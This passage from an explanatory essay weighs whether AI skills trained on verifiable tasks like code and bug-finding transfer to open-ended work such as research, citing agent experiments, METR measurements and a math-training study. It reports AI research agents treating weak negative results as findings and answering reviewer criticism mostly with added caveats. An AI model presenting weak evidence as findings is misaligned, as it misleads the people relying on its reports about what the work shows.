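The grading, however, depended on running programs. An input counted as a success if the faulty and repaired versions gave different results. The repair therefore served as a specification, and it existed only because someone had already found the bug. The researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning, but the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, so a few successes may have been lucky. In a separate search, they found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and other software. A new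 bug has no repaired version to compare with, so someone has to judge whether the program's behaviour is wrong.

### Whether training on checkable tasks carries over

Developers can train models heavily on mathematics and code because computers can check the answers. If the skills carry over to tasks that computers can't check, the lack of a specification matters less. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that the skills carry over well and see "a growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

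Their main evidence is an experiment on research, where people have to discover much of what a good result requires as they work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference.

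The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions close to those of the original authors. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets and treated weak negative results as findings. Human reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either and raised many of the same problems. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, even though they had hours left and had spent less than half of their budget for model calls. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions.

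Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Developers have since released stronger models. Kapoor helped lead the experiment, so the essay and the experiment are not independent evidence. The results also cover only one summer, so they can't show that any gap is growing.

METR's measurements point to a similar gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI in one task, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people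 at scoring philosophical arguments.

However, in METR's 2025 data, models improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks, so the gap did not widen over that period. Newer models also find more of Anthropic's logic bugs when they have to infer the rule from the code, which takes some judgement about what a programmer intended. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 by reviewing code, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. But these comparisons can't separate the effect of training on checkable tasks from everything else that changed between models.

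The strongest evidence for transfer comes from a controlled experiment. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, also improved in other subjects, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities. In an earlier comparison of more than 20 existing models, the researchers had found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved at other things, so the training method seems to matter a great deal. The other subjects in the experiment included science questions, planning and following instructions, and nearly all had answers that a computer could check. The experiment is therefore good evidence that skills carry over from one checkable subject to another, but much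 weaker evidence that they carry over to writing a fair summary or posing a useful research question.
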